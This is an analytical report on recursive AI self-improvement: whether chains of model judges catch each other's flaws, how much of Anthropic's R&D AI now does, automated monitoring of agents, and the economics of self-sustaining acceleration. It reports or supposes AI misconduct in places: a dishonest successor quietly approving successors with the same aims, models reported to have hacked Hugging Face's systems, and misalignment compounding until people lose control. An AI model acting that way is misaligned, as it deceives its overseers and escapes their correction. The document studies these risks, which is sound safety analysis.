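The figure of 40 per cent is based on the assumption that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. But a successor may share its predecessor's architecture, training data and reward models, and may learn from text that the predecessor wrote. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes even when they come from different developers.

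In the extreme case, the training method has a 5 per cent chance of producing a flaw that no model in the family can detect, and the judges make no other mistakes. Then either all ten approvals are wrong or none are.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pass at any given step | 5% | 5% |
| At least one wrong pass in ten steps | 40% | 5% |
| Average number of wrong passes in ten steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
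| The next model also misses a flaw that the last one missed | 20% | 100% |

Far fewer chains go wrong with a shared blind spot than with independent mistakes, but those that do never recover. Suppose that every new model also re-examines all the earlier ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three such checks in a row miss a particular flaw is 0.8 per cent, so most flaws are found within a generation or two. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after ten steps is about 6 per cent, and another independent judge would reduce that to about 1 per cent. If the models share a blind spot, the risk is 5 per cent after ten steps and stays there however many related models check again.

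Real mistakes are presumably a mixture. If a share $s$ of the missed flaws lies in a shared blind spot and judges miss the others independently with probability $f$, the chance that a missed flaw survives $k$ further checks is

$$s + (1-s)f^k$$

If $f$ is 20 per cent and half of the missed flaws are in a shared blind spot, 60 per cent of those missed flaws remain after one check and just over 50 per cent remain after three. More checks by similar models cannot bring the figure below 50 per cent.

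If later models never find a mistake in an earlier approval, the judges may be excellent or they may all share a blind spot. Occasionally finding a past mistake would be reassuring in one respect, because it would show that the models' blind spots differ.

### Whether a later model can find earlier mistakes

A more capable successor might notice what its predecessor missed. The measurements of judging advantage support this, because judges did best when they were strong and the producer was weak. A successor reviewing its predecessor's work is in that position, but a model assessing its successor is a weaker judge of a stronger producer.

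At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which experienced engineers had missed. The figure is self-reported and concerns ordinary software bugs. Anthropic could check the reviewer against these bugs because the incidents had already exposed them, but it would have no known answer to check against for a subtle mistake in a safety assessment.

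The argument works best for mistakes that leave the successor itself sound. If Agent 1 used a poor honesty test but Agent 2 happened to be honest, Agent 2 can point out that the test was poor. But if Agent 2 was dishonest and passed, the model best placed to find the mistake is the dishonest one now in charge. It could approve a successor with the same aims and never have to act on them openly itself.

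Some misaligned models would not hide the mistake. A model whose only flaw is flattering users may still report accurately that its predecessor's test missed the flattery, much as Christiano expects a corrigible system to help correct its own values. Developers can also ask models from other companies to look for such mistakes. But a correct report helps only if it arrives before the flawed model has done serious damage or built several successors.

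### Capability and alignment need separate judges

A chain of successors requires judging whether each new model is more capable and whether it is aligned. Being able to judge one does not imply being able to judge the other. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research has tight feedback, since developers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment research must rely on substitute measurements. They also expect alignment to become harder to judge over time, because a more capable model can be misaligned in more ways.

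| Judging advantage | Speed of improvement | Reliability of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Large for capability and alignment | Fast, because each round keeps real improvements | High, provided that the judges do not share blind spots |
| Large for capability only | Fast, at least in abilities that tests can measure | Low, and falling as models outgrow their judges |
| Small for both | Slow, because selection is little better than chance, so progress depends on people and more computing power | Low, but people have more time to notice problems |

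Many safety researchers fear the combination of a large verification advantage for capability and a small one for alignment. If judges are good only at assessing capability, benchmark scores keep rising and new models keep passing safety assessments, so developers see no obvious reason to stop. They would be more likely to notice a problem if judges were poor at both, because progress would stall. The evidence on crisp and fuzzy tasks suggests that the combination researchers fear is also the one to expect.

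Faster development makes this problem worse. Suppose the first successor takes a year to build and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. If a careful safety assessment takes four months, then from the sixth successor onwards, each model takes longer to assess than to build. The developers must then either slow down or shorten the assessment, just as the models become harder to assess.

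### How much of the building AI already does

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, and nearly all of it is self-reported. The company's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026), uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

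By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large portions of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

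Models can do a larger share of the work without speeding up research by the same proportion. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before and standard economic assumptions hold. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

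Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report says that AI has made internal research significantly faster, but Anthropic does not yet believe that AI has doubled the pace. The estimates are compatible, because a researcher who produces more may still have to wait for computing power or for someone to check the results.

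Outside reviewers have criticized such evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and because people tend to misjudge how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

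### Fixed goals and research judgement

Anthropic's tests of its models fit the pattern in which capability is easier to judge. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Timing the code and running the checks is enough to judge the result. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

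Research judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. But these moments were picked because the researcher had chosen badly, and at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

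### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each new model should make the next one arrive sooner, but progress might still slow down as ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when the loop would sustain itself, meaning that capabilities would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

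$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each increase in efficiency by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the capability index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

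Cunningham and colleagues started from the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported to estimate the actual gain. The index rose by 16 points between February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. They think even this figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, it would be only about 4 per cent per point.

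However, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. They consider the calculation very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their model also separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in work that is easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics, with progress slower in fields where work is harder to verify. They do not model alignment research, but much of it is hard to verify, so their result adds to the worry that capability will improve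 faster than oversight. They also warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

The same reasoning suggests that if AI improves only the easily checked parts of model training, the other parts become the bottleneck. If two processes each use half of the computing power, nearly eliminating one's share can at most double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also begins to improve the other parts. A large judging advantage in some parts of capabilities research may therefore produce a burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration.

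### People as the bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as AI writes more of its code. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose writing takes 80 per cent of the time on a code change and review takes 20. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 3.6 times faster, and review now takes most of the time. Halving the review time would have increased the pace by 11 per cent before the speedup, but increases it by 56 per cent afterwards. As AI gets better at producing work, a developer therefore gains more by checking less of it or by letting AI do the checking.

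At Anthropic, AI already does most of the checking of AI agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each case is a single transcript, people see about one in every one to two million. These figures, again the company's own, measure how often the monitors raised an alarm but not how often they missed a problem.

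Anthropic also estimated that, in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the portion used by AI-driven research. It calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (September 2026) reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' access to its systems and data. These evaluators could test figures that outsiders currently have to take on trust.

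### What the companies say about compounding errors

Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that organisations and societies need tools to "validate and verify" that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions. Axios also reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. Ghaffary reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI said, in an update on its efforts to automate research, that it had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face's systems.

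*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, addresses the successor chain most directly. They say that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. They also describe a hopeful alternative, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not, or wise enough to halt development if they find none. Favaro and Clark do not estimate the probability of either outcome, and say that how alignment turns out in such a future is among the things they are least certain about. They add that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which outcome is happening.
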